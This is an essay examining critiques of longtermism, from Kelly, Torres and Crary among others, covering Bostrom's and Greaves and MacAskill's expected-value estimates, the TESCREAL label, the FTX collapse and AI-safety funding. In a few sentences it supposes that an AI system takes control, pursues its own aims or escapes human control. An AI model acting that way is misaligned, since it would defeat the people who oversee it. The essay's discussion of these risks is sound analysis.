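# Jemima Kelly's critique of longtermism and its claims about future people

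## The longtermist argument up to 2022

Jemima Kelly, a Financial Times columnist, covered currency markets and bitcoin for Reuters before joining the paper, according to her Bitcoin Amsterdam speaker profile, *Jemima Kelly*. She criticizes longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral priorities today. She objects to its defenders putting speculative future populations ahead of people who are suffering now, and to its appeal to rich technology donors.

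Most of the defenders she has in mind worked in or around Oxford. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, named and popularised longtermism. Nick Bostrom, who founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, had already worked out much of the arithmetic. Their audience came largely from effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good.

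### Three premises

In the popular version of the argument, people not yet born matter morally, their number could be enormous, and what we do today can improve their lives. In *The Case for Longtermism*, an essay for The New York Times, MacAskill concludes from these premises that anyone who wants to help others as much as possible has to consider the long-term effects of their actions.

MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards on the path, where a child might later cut herself. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether this happens in a week, a decade or a century, because the harm is the same. In *Longtermism*, a page on his website, he gives the second example of nuclear waste, which we don't leave in the desert on the grounds that it will only start to leak in several centuries.

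Both examples concern people who will exist and suffer the harm. They show that injuring someone is still wrong if she lives later. Much of the larger argument also needs the claim that it is good to bring more people into existence, or bad if those people never exist, and the examples don't show this.

The second premise rests on an estimate of how much human life lies ahead. MacAskill estimates that humans have so far lived about four trillion years in total. If the species lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with a population a tenth of its present size, that comes to about 800 trillion years of life. About 99.5% of all human experience would then still lie ahead.

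The third premise is the hardest to defend, and MacAskill says his own biggest reservation was about what anyone can actually do for people so far off. He answers that some effects are predictable even when most are not. For example, if humanity dies out, there will be no future people. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. MacAskill's list includes advanced AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war, extreme climate change and global totalitarianism. He also thinks people can shape the far future by changing what humanity values, provided the change lasts.

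MacAskill denies that longtermism requires sacrificing the present for posterity, and he points out that some actions benefit both. Moving off fossil fuels, for example, prevents deaths from air pollution today and also slows warming. Strong longtermism makes the bolder claim that far-future effects matter most in the most important choices made today. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, distinguish the view that the long-term future is *among the* key moral priorities of our time from the view that it is *the* key one. Giving most of one's money to malaria charities is compatible with the first view but much harder to reconcile with the second.

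### Bostrom's calculation

People usually move from the modest view to the strong one because of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five for certain. By this measure, a very small chance of a big enough benefit can outweigh a certain but smaller one.

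Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied the measure to human extinction. He began with a deliberately modest future in which nobody leaves Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then about 10^16 lives are still to come (10^9 people times 10^9 years, divided by 100). Now suppose that some action lowers the risk of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point. One millionth is 10^-6 and a percentage point is 10^-2, so the reduction is 10^-8. Multiplying gives

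10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8,

or a hundred million lives in expectation.

Bostrom also made a much larger estimate, that a mature civilisation could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives of ordinary length if it spread through space and ran minds on computers. He gave this figure only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives, and then considered a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. He described the result as worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which would be 10^20 lives. But 10^50 × 10^-20 is 10^30, so his stated ratio is too small by a factor of ten billion.

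The error works against his own case, and the quantities are so large that it doesn't change the conclusion, even though it is ten orders of magnitude.

The more important limitation is that Bostrom assumed the risk reductions. He estimated what a reduction of 10^-8 would be worth, but did not show that any particular programme would achieve it or what it would cost. His practical advice was correspondingly general. His rule, which he called maxipok, was to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

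### The comparison with bed nets

Hilary Greaves, also an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill tried to estimate what the reductions would cost. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they claim that in the most important decisions facing people today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The "far future" starts at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. They mean decisions about how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that can go to any cause, and about which career a person should choose. They leave open whether the thesis holds for other choices, and they don't say that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms.

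"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses insecticide-treated bed nets as its benchmark. Distributing nets in malarial regions saves a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. To establish strong longtermism, the paper needs to show at least one way of spending $100 that would benefit the far future by much more than this.

The argument then depends on how many future beings they expect. They give some credence to space settlement and conscious digital minds, and their main estimate is 10^24. Because some readers may doubt those scenarios, they repeat the calculation with a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14. The restricted estimate assumes ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years, with no space settlement or digital minds.

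Greaves and MacAskill estimate at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. At those minimums, the absolute reduction in risk is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A $100 donation is a ten-millionth of the billion, so it reduces the risk by 10^-12. Multiplied by the restricted estimate of 10^14 people, that is 100 lives, or 4,000 times what the bed nets achieve.

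They made similar estimates for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against an extinction-level pandemic. In expected lives saved per $100, the results are:

| Spending | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
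| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, all three interventions beat bed nets. On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection falls far short of bed nets, pandemic preparedness falls slightly short, and only AI safety does better. But AI safety also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate the cost of a survey of the sky, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety. The 0.1% is their own conservative discount on expert opinion (a survey of 352 AI researchers had produced a median of 5%), and the claim that $1 billion averts one catastrophe in a hundred is also their estimate. A reader who will not count on space settlement or digital minds must therefore rely on the least measurable of the three cases.

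Greaves and MacAskill give an example of numbers low enough for the argument to fail. If the restricted estimate is used, the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on reducing it saves 0.001 lives, fewer than $100 spent on bed nets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious.

They have a fallback for readers who doubt all three programmes. Society could fund research into what would help the far future, or invest the money until a good opportunity turns up. To reject the argument as intractable, a critic would have to hold that nothing available now helps and that nothing is likely to be found later. But the fallback assumes that later governments and donors would act on the research and spend the savings well.

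The argument also depends on how little the world was spending on long-term projects in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill noted that only one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus, with spending of under $30 million a year. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. Because the thesis is about where the next dollar should go, its truth could change from one decade to the next.

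So far this is a claim about which options are best, and many people deny that we are always obliged to do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add an argument about duty. They argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral prohibition applies. They think a rich-world donor choosing between charities meets these conditions. The argument is most persuasive when the donor has already decided how much to give. It is less clear how much of its income a society should divert from people alive today. On that question, Greaves and MacAskill say only that present spending is far below any plausible limit.

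They also say the weakest points in their case are the cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness (being unable to tell whether an act's distant effects are good or bad on balance) and fanaticism (preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a near-certain large one).

### What depends on the total view

Bostrom's multiplication counts each of the 10^16 lives that extinction would prevent as a loss. This follows from the total view, which holds that adding happy lives makes the world better, other things being equal. If a happy person's existence is good, then her failure to exist is bad, other things being equal, and extinction multiplies that loss by the number of lives it prevents.

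Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it isn't worse for those who would have come afterwards, because they never exist. The 10^16 future lives then don't count towards the case for preventing extinction, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this case may depend on controversial views about whether such lives count.

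Several concerns about future people do not depend on the view that extra lives are good in themselves. The broken glass is one, since the child will exist and can be hurt. Ordinary concern about climate change and nuclear waste is another. Greaves and MacAskill put most weight on a different case, in which AI fixes the character of a civilisation that will be large and long-lived whatever happens. A dictator might use AI to make his rule permanent, or an AI system might take control itself and pursue its own aims. A vast population exists either way, so the concern is how well those lives go.

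This reply is good, but it holds only under certain conditions. Different futures contain different people, and on a strict person-affecting view, populations with different members can't be compared, so neither future can be ranked above the other. Greaves and MacAskill reject such views as implausible. They also point out that a similar refusal to compare populations would threaten the duty to fight climate change, because climate policy also changes who is born.

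The other condition concerns who lives in these futures. If an AI system kills or replaces humanity, the later population consists of machines, whose welfare matters only if they are conscious. The restricted estimate of 10^14 excludes digital minds. On that estimate, a takeover that leaves no humans is extinction, and how bad it is for the future again depends on the total view. The remaining case is lasting tyranny over human beings, and Greaves and MacAskill give no separate probability for it.

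The calculation can also leave out future people. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, an AI risk reduction of 10^-12 per $100 saves an expected 0.008 lives, about a third of what bed nets achieve. With the surveyed median risk of 5% instead of the cautious 0.1%, the figure rises to 0.4 lives, sixteen times what bed nets achieve. So someone who thinks the danger is that high, and who accepts the guess about what $1 billion can do, has a reason to fund AI safety without longtermism.

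Whichever view of population is right, the argument depends on giving future welfare the same weight as present welfare. Greaves and MacAskill make this assumption, and they say that discounting welfare even modestly for coming later would defeat the argument. At 1% a year, an endless future with a steady population counts for only as much as the next hundred years would without discounting. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, for roughly the reason the broken glass example suggests.

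### From poverty charity to a best-known book

MacAskill came to longtermism from poverty work. In 2009 he and the philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, and he writes that the organisation has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for causes such as bed nets and deworming medicine. He says the idea of helping unknown future people at first left him cold by comparison. But the two ideas are close, because effective altruists already held that a stranger's distance in space is no reason to discount her interests, and longtermists say the same about distance in time. Effective altruists also compare charities by expected lives saved, and once future lives count, a very large future population starts to dominate the comparison. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017 (Steele, 2022, *Longtermism*).

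Alice Crary, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, disputes the usual order of events. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Crary (2026) argues that the movement itself stemmed from discussions of advanced AI. She points out that Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2006, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose online community worried about advanced AI, posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement adopted the name. Her dates show that the two sets of ideas were in contact from the start, but they are also compatible with MacAskill's account of his own path and with Giving What We Can's fundraising for bed nets and deworming.

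Until 2022 the argument circulated mainly among philosophers and effective altruists. That August MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers built on the three premises. Reich and Manuali, reviewing it for Democracy Journal, called its publication "the splashiest arrival of a philosophy book in recent memory." It came with a Time cover, a New Yorker profile of MacAskill and praise on Twitter from Elon Musk.

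## Kelly's objections and the public criticism of longtermism

Kelly became known at FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets and finance blog, and now writes a column on society, politics and ideas, according to her profile for the HowTheLightGetsIn festival. Searches for this report found no readable copy or dated quotation of a column by her on longtermism or effective altruism. Her objections to speculative populations and rich donors are therefore known only in outline, and it isn't clear whom she names, how she argues or what she concedes.

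Émile Torres, an intellectual historian and former believer in longtermism, has made a much fuller public case against it. In *Against longtermism*, an October 2021 essay quoted in the MetaFilter thread *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), Torres recalled publishing a book defending the general idea four years earlier, but now called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today."

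Torres turned against effective altruism around the same time. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, calling the movement "the devil" in 2019. Torres strongly disagreed at first but had basically come to agree a few months later.

### One billion poor people or ten billion future ones

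Torres's best-known example appeared in July 2021, in the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Suppose you can either lift one billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001% of the 10^23 people who, by Bostrom's estimate, could exist if humanity colonised the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. As a fraction, that percentage is 10^-13, so the number of future people who benefit is

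10^23 × 10^-13 = 10^10,

or ten billion. That is ten times as many people as in the first option, and Torres says that longtermists would find the choice obvious.

The example shows that the size of the fraction matters little once the population is large enough. But it is simpler than the choices longtermists discuss, because Torres compares numbers of people and treats both benefits as certain. A donation to AI safety has a tiny probability of producing a huge benefit. If the second option had less than a 10% chance of working, it would help fewer people in expectation than the first, and a longtermist who compared only those numbers would choose to help the poor. Helping the poor would also produce the larger total benefit if each future person gained less than a tenth of what a poor person gains by escaping extreme poverty.

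This doesn't help a longtermist much, since Torres could make the fraction bigger. The size of the future population matters more. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 people, which leaves out space settlement, Torres's fraction comes to ten people. Almost anyone would then help the billion. So the dilemma only arises for someone who takes galactic settlement seriously enough to include it in the calculation.

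It also matters whether the ten billion people will exist whatever we do. If they will, and we could spare them something as bad as extreme poverty, the longtermist's answer is much less strange, and a critic has to explain why their distance in time should count against them. If the benefit is existence itself, the answer depends on the total view. Torres describes them as people who could exist if we colonised space, which suggests the second reading. The example seems most damaging on that reading, because we would be leaving a billion actual people in poverty for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist and so would miss nothing.

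Torres supports the charge by quoting Greaves and MacAskill, who wrote that when we evaluate actions we can often "simply ignore" their effects over the first century or even the first millennium. The line comes from a 2019 draft and includes the qualifier "in the first instance". Still, Torres isn't misrepresenting the arithmetic, because on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, leaving out the lives that bed nets save would make no noticeable difference to the comparison with AI safety.

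### Could the argument excuse harm?

So far the charge is neglect. Torres also argues that the same reasoning could excuse doing serious harm to people alive now.

The title of the MetaFilter thread comes from a 2002 paper in which Bostrom wrote that history's worst disasters, including the world wars and the Black Death, were tragic for the people they struck but "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole. He meant that they had not much changed the total amount of human happiness or the long-term fate of the species. He may be right about the totals, but Torres worries about what people will tolerate, or do, once they get used to looking at suffering this way.

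Torres has quoted an example from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is otherwise fairly sympathetic to work on existential risk. In the example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who this person is or where in Germany they are. Häggström fears that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. On Bostrom's Earth-only figure of 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10^10 lives, roughly 120 times the population of Germany.

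Longtermists can reply by accepting moral limits on what anyone may do for the sake of the future. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty applies only to actions that violate no serious moral prohibition, and Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb and said that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. This is a better reply than saying that a nuclear attack would itself endanger humanity and so would fail even by Bostrom's measure. That claim is probably true, but relying on it makes the wrongness of killing 80 million people depend on an estimate of the side effects.

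So longtermism as these philosophers state it does not permit the attack. Torres's remaining charge is a prediction that people who believe 10^16 lives are at stake will find it harder to respect the limits, whatever the philosophers wrote. This is plausible, and political movements with utopian aims give some reason to worry about it, but Häggström's thought experiment can't show how likely it is.

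Torres thought that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was a real case of longtermism causing harm. Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, blamed longtermism for "fraud, corruption and disaster" and claimed to be surprised only that the outcome wasn't worse. This is a stronger claim than the one about Germany, because the alleged harm has already happened. To establish it, Torres would need evidence about why Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, acted as he did. Showing that he could have justified fraud by expected value isn't enough, since people also commit fraud for ordinary reasons.

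### Balwit's reply and Torres's answer

Avital Balwit, a defender of longtermism, replied to this sort of criticism by returning to the modest definition, that the long-term future is only *a* key moral priority, and to the three premises that MacAskill also uses.

Those premises don't imply that anyone should leave a billion people in poverty, let alone bomb Germany. If longtermism consists only of those premises, Torres has attacked a position that many longtermists don't hold.

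In *A harmful idea*, an answer posted on LessWrong, Torres calls the definition "very misleading" but blames longtermism's leading evangelists rather than Balwit. Torres had already explained the objection in *Against longtermism*. As developed by Bostrom and Nick Beckstead, another philosopher who worked at Oxford, longtermism goes well beyond caring about the long term or the wellbeing of future generations. According to Torres, it relies on an analogy between humanity and a single person. Someone who dies young never fulfils her potential, and longtermists think the same can happen to a species.

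It is fair to criticize the analogy between a young woman's death and human extinction. When a young woman dies, she loses the rest of her life, but if humanity dies out before settling the galaxy, it's much less clear who has lost that future. A defender of the total view will say that the loss doesn't need a victim, because the world contains less good than it could have. But that is a controversial claim about value, and Balwit's three premises don't include it.

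Balwit and Torres are mostly talking about different claims. Balwit's definition is accurate for the modest view, which is all that many longtermists hold. But Torres is right that several of the same philosophers also defend strong longtermism, and quoting the modest definition doesn't answer an objection to the strong one. To answer Torres, Balwit would have to show either that strong longtermism doesn't have the consequences Torres describes or that few influential people act on it. Torres would have to show that the modest view tends to turn into the strong one. There is some reason to expect this, since adding expected value and a very large population to the three premises gets most of the way to strong longtermism. But a longtermist who refuses to put such numbers into the calculation can consistently hold only the modest view.

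*A harmful idea* also accuses institutes like Bostrom's of wanting Oxford's prestige while controlling what their staff say in public. If that's true, outsiders should be more careful about assuming that a published defence of longtermism gives its author's full opinion, but the accusation doesn't affect whether the definition is any good.

### TESCREAL

Torres had extended this criticism to effective altruism as a whole by the time of *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview with Current Affairs editor Nathan J. Robinson. Around the same time, Torres and Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of AI ethics at Google, coined the label TESCREAL for seven futurist movements that they treat as one bundle.

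Science commentator Anjana Ahuja brought the label to Financial Times readers in her 2023 column *We need to examine the beliefs of today’s tech luminaries*, which is available as a repost from Today in the Markets. She explains the seven movements roughly as follows.

| Letters | Movement | Main idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | Transhumanism | Technology should enhance human bodies and minds |
| E | Extropianism | Science and technology will extend life indefinitely |
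| S | Singularitarianism | Artificial superintelligence will overtake human intelligence |
| C | Cosmism | Humanity should cure death and spread into space |
| R | Rationalism | Reason should be the supreme guide |
| EA | Effective altruism | Calculation shows how to benefit others most |
| L | Longtermism | We have duties to people who do not yet exist |

Kelly's full definition of longtermism is harsher than the version in the table. She calls it a radical form of utilitarianism on which we have responsibilities to people who don't yet exist, "even at the expense of those who currently do". At best, this describes strong longtermism. MacAskill denies that the modest view requires sacrificing the present, and a longtermist doesn't have to be a utilitarian. Toby Ord, for example, also bases our duties to later generations on the work and sacrifices of earlier ones, which we can reciprocate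 only by helping those who come after us.

Gebru and Torres set out their argument in a paper that was an unpublished draft when Ahuja wrote and appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has produced systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power while their makers talk about benefiting humanity. They compare this to the conduct of 20th-century eugenicists. They also argue that nobody should build a system with no defined purpose, because nobody can properly test its safety. Torres told Ahuja that the bundle centres on a "techno-utopian vision" in which immortal posthumans colonise the universe and run virtual worlds containing trillions of digital people.

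Ahuja is more interested in what the label explains about the people running AI companies. She points out that Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars, has expressed sympathy for longtermism and owns Neuralink, which she describes as essentially a transhumanist company. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, has backed anti-ageing technologies and a rival to Neuralink. Both men invested in OpenAI. In her view, repeated talk of an AI apocalypse makes such people look like guardians of humanity and the technology seem inevitable. She says it also distracts from existing harms, such as algorithms that push black patients down the queue for certain medical procedures.

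Ahuja shows that these interests often occur together in the same rich men, but this isn't enough to support the claim about distraction. A newspaper reader who worries about extinction may worry less about biased algorithms, but alarm about AI may also make people more willing to regulate all of it, and Ahuja offers no evidence to decide between the two. We also can't judge how large a risk is by whether a billionaire has a convenient reason to believe in it.

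In the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan objected to the label itself because it lumps together people who disagree. It covers investors who paid for the development of AGI and also Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone and has called for a halt. On whether to build AGI, Yudkowsky is closer to Gebru and Torres than to OpenAI's investors. The label also covers effective altruists who give all their donations to malaria charities and have no opinion about colonizing galaxies.

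Torres can answer that people can share a picture of the future and still disagree bitterly about how to get there. Yudkowsky and an optimistic investor may both imagine a universe full of flourishing digital minds, and may differ only on whether AGI leads to it or destroys the chance. It seems reasonable to assess this as intellectual history, using documents that show who read whom, who shared mailing lists and institutes, and who borrowed which idea. But the label is much less useful for predicting what a particular person wants, and it is even worse as grounds for blaming one part of the bundle for what another part does, such as holding an effective altruist who buys bed nets responsible for Neuralink.

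### How far Kelly agrees with Torres

Kelly's two objections broadly match two of Torres's. Both critics think longtermists give speculative people too much weight, and both distrust the philosophy's rich supporters. Torres goes much further, and by 2026 was calling effective altruism "a dangerous cult" that had done a great deal of harm. That criticism covers the whole movement, including the part that funds work against poverty.

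Neither of Kelly's objections requires that verdict. Someone can think that 10^23 hypothetical people should have no place in a charity's budget and still regard the philosophers who put them there as harmless. They can also think that billionaires have too much say over which dangers get attention, without believing that seven movements form a single ideology or that longtermism caused a fraud. The weaknesses of TESCREAL as a label therefore don't weaken Kelly's objections. Her premises may well differ from Torres's too. Her complaint about speculative populations could rest on doubt that we can predict so far ahead, or on the view that merely possible people have no claim on us, and a longtermist would have to answer these quite differently.

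## Wealthy technology donors before and after the collapse of FTX

Kelly and Torres both complain about longtermism's rich supporters, but this complaint can mean different things. A critic may mean that technology donors like longtermism because it suits them, or that their money has changed what longtermists believe and work on. Some critics may also treat the donors' support as a reason to think longtermism is false.

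These claims need different evidence. Tweets and gifts can show that donors like the philosophy. To show that they like it because it suits them, a critic also has to check what else they fund and whether they still fund longtermist work that threatens their businesses. To show that money changed the ideas, a critic needs cases where researchers or institutions would have taken different positions without it. The claim about truth also needs an argument for treating a belief's backers as evidence against it.

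### Tallinn, Musk and the early institutes

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other existential risks. Crary (2026) reports in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that Musk gave the institute $14 million. She says most of its funding came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it $650 million in 2021.

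In 2022 Musk linked to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argues that colonising space is so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be our top moral priority. Musk called it "likely the most important paper ever written". That August he told his more than 120 million Twitter followers that MacAskill's new book was "a close match for my philosophy". Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, dates this remark to 2 August.

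Bostrom's conclusion reflects well on Elon Musk, who owns a rocket company. Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk’s useful philosopher*, argues that longtermism makes billionaires' existing plans look moral and scholarly, such as Musk's Mars colony and Jeff Bezos's floating space colonies. MacAskill told an interviewer that he worried people would hear "longtermism" and think of Musk's worldview, and he rejected the idea that we should take big risks to make the far future utopian. Musk can still use MacAskill's book to justify what he already wanted to do, even though MacAskill did not mean it that way.

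Donors' money is unlikely to have produced the idea, since Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" years before either of Tallinn's institutes existed. Crary traces its vision of the future to a mailing list for Extropians that Bostrom joined as a graduate student, and whose members also included Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. If she's right, many technology leaders already shared the vision before Oxford philosophers gave them an argument for it, which would explain why they took to longtermism so quickly.

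### Bankman-Fried's Future Fund

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, in 2012 and advised him to "earn to give", meaning to take a highly paid job and donate much of the income. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, puts Bankman-Fried's peak fortune above $25 billion. His FTX Foundation gave away $50 million in 2021. By mid-2022, according to Carmichael, FTX sources had earmarked $16.5 billion for effective altruism, nearly all of which depended on the value of Bankman-Fried's companies.

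The foundation's Future Fund made grants for longtermist work, and MacAskill was one of its unpaid advisers. The fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. It committed roughly $7 million more for fellowships, prizes and similar spending at these and other organisations linked to him. Even if every grant was sensible, some of the donor's advisers also had roles in organisations that needed his money.

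Carmichael quotes a pseudonymous writer, Sven Rone, who warned in September 2022 that relying on Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest and that any scandal involving him would damage the movement. FTX filed for bankruptcy two months later, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to pay the debts of his trading firm, Alameda Research. MacAskill and four other advisers had resigned the day before the filing.

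In a public statement, MacAskill said that if the people involved had committed fraud, they had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, and added, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He had once thought it unlikely that anyone would misuse the movement's ideas to cause harm, and now said he had probably been wrong. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven charges of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. In *The two podcasts where I discuss FTX are now out*, a forum post from April 2024, MacAskill said his lawyers had strongly opposed his speaking publicly. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right communication decisions would have been.

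MacAskill could fairly say that fraud broke the movement's rules, because he and Toby Ord had both argued against such reasoning in books before the collapse. But Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jones and Klemperer (2022), in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, that effective altruists talk about moral safeguards without making clear where they draw the lines or why. He thinks earning to give was a reason for Bankman-Fried to take risky bets, possibly including fraudulent ones, whenever the payoff for the movement was large enough.

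The verdict doesn't establish whether he reasoned this way, and Kemp's account is a criticism of effective altruism more than of longtermism. MacAskill gave the advice five years before he coined the word "longtermism", and a person can take reckless bets to pay for bed nets just as easily as for AI safety.

The affair is better evidence that money weakened scrutiny. Crary cites reporting that effective altruists raised concerns in 2018 about Bankman-Fried's conduct. Kemp says that MacAskill later put Bankman-Fried in touch with Musk about buying Twitter and vouched for his character. Kemp adds that nobody in the movement seemed troubled that Bankman-Fried openly made his money from cryptocurrency and spent it on Super Bowl advertisements and lobbying. None of this means that MacAskill knew about the misuse of deposits, which professional investors also missed. But a movement that prided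 itself on assessing risk apparently failed to examine one of its biggest donors.

### Crary and Kemp on what the money does

Crary calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event", and her main complaint would apply even if every donor obeyed the law. She argues that longtermists don't criticize the economic system that made their donors rich, which lets donors see themselves as saviours of the world rather than part of what is wrong with it. On climate change, for example, she says MacAskill and Ord consider only remedies that leave that system alone, such as clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but he recommends achieving this by donating to effective nonprofits, which Crary thinks makes his talk of systemic change empty.

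Her 2026 text applies the argument to AI companies. She says longtermism lets them present building AGI as philanthropy, and quotes Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." She also objects that AI safety work covers only the danger of a rogue machine, leaving out biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use.

AI is a poor example of an industry that longtermists leave unexamined, since many of them say AI might kill everyone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Musk signed it, but he founded an AI company that same year, so a pause might mostly have held up his competitors. Crary makes a better, narrower point that someone can spend a career asking whether an AI system will escape human control without ever asking who should own it or how the company treats the people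 who label its data. However, she doesn't show that the money would have gone to those questions if longtermists hadn't received it.

Kemp's argument is about which philosophers become famous. He thinks effective altruists turned from poverty towards the far future partly because MacAskill was persuasive, but also because this suited donors such as Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He asks us to imagine a MacAskill with the same background and rhetorical skill who campaigned for degrowth and for moratoriums on facial recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. Kemp says it is "unquestionable" that billionaires would not have backed him.

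On this account, donors only need to choose among sincere philosophers, and the ones they choose get the institutes and the publicity. Nobody has to be bribed or even change their mind, which makes Kemp's claim more believable than a story about corruption, but also harder to test.

Still, Kemp is too confident. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Musk signed that too. Degrowth is a better example, because it would threaten the fortunes that pay for the grants. Kemp himself was criticising the movement's billionaires while at an institute that Tallinn had helped to found, so evidently not everyone was kept from speaking out by the money.

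*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), which draws on interviews in the movement, confirms part of his story. It reports that many effective altruist organisations moved from global poverty to AI risk, and that members disagreed about which causes should come first. One interviewee still gave mostly to malaria charities and called the huge expected values in longtermist arguments "magic numbers".

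But donors' preferences are only one explanation of the move. People may have found the arguments persuasive, or noticed how fast AI was improving. Records of proposals that funders rejected would help separate these explanations, but neither Crary nor Kemp cites any.

### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

After FTX collapsed, the movement relied heavily on Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the couple had by then given over $4 billion to causes including global health, farm animals, housing and AI safety. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that they had set up a separate research organisation with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, instead of hiring staff for their own foundation. This gave researchers a large part in choosing the causes, though the donors could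 still decide whether to fund them.

Coefficient Giving's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much goes to the causes longtermists favour. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) give the annual totals, and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives the figures for AI and biosecurity.

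| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by about September |
| All causes | roughly 650 (implied by reported growth) | over 1,000 | about 2,000 expected |

On these numbers, AI and biosecurity received about 30% of the money in 2024 and about 40% in 2025, and could receive more than half in 2026. This spending isn't only for future people, since an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster would also kill people alive now. But Alexander Berger, the chief executive, explained the early interest in AI safety to Smith in terms a longtermist would recognise: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome".

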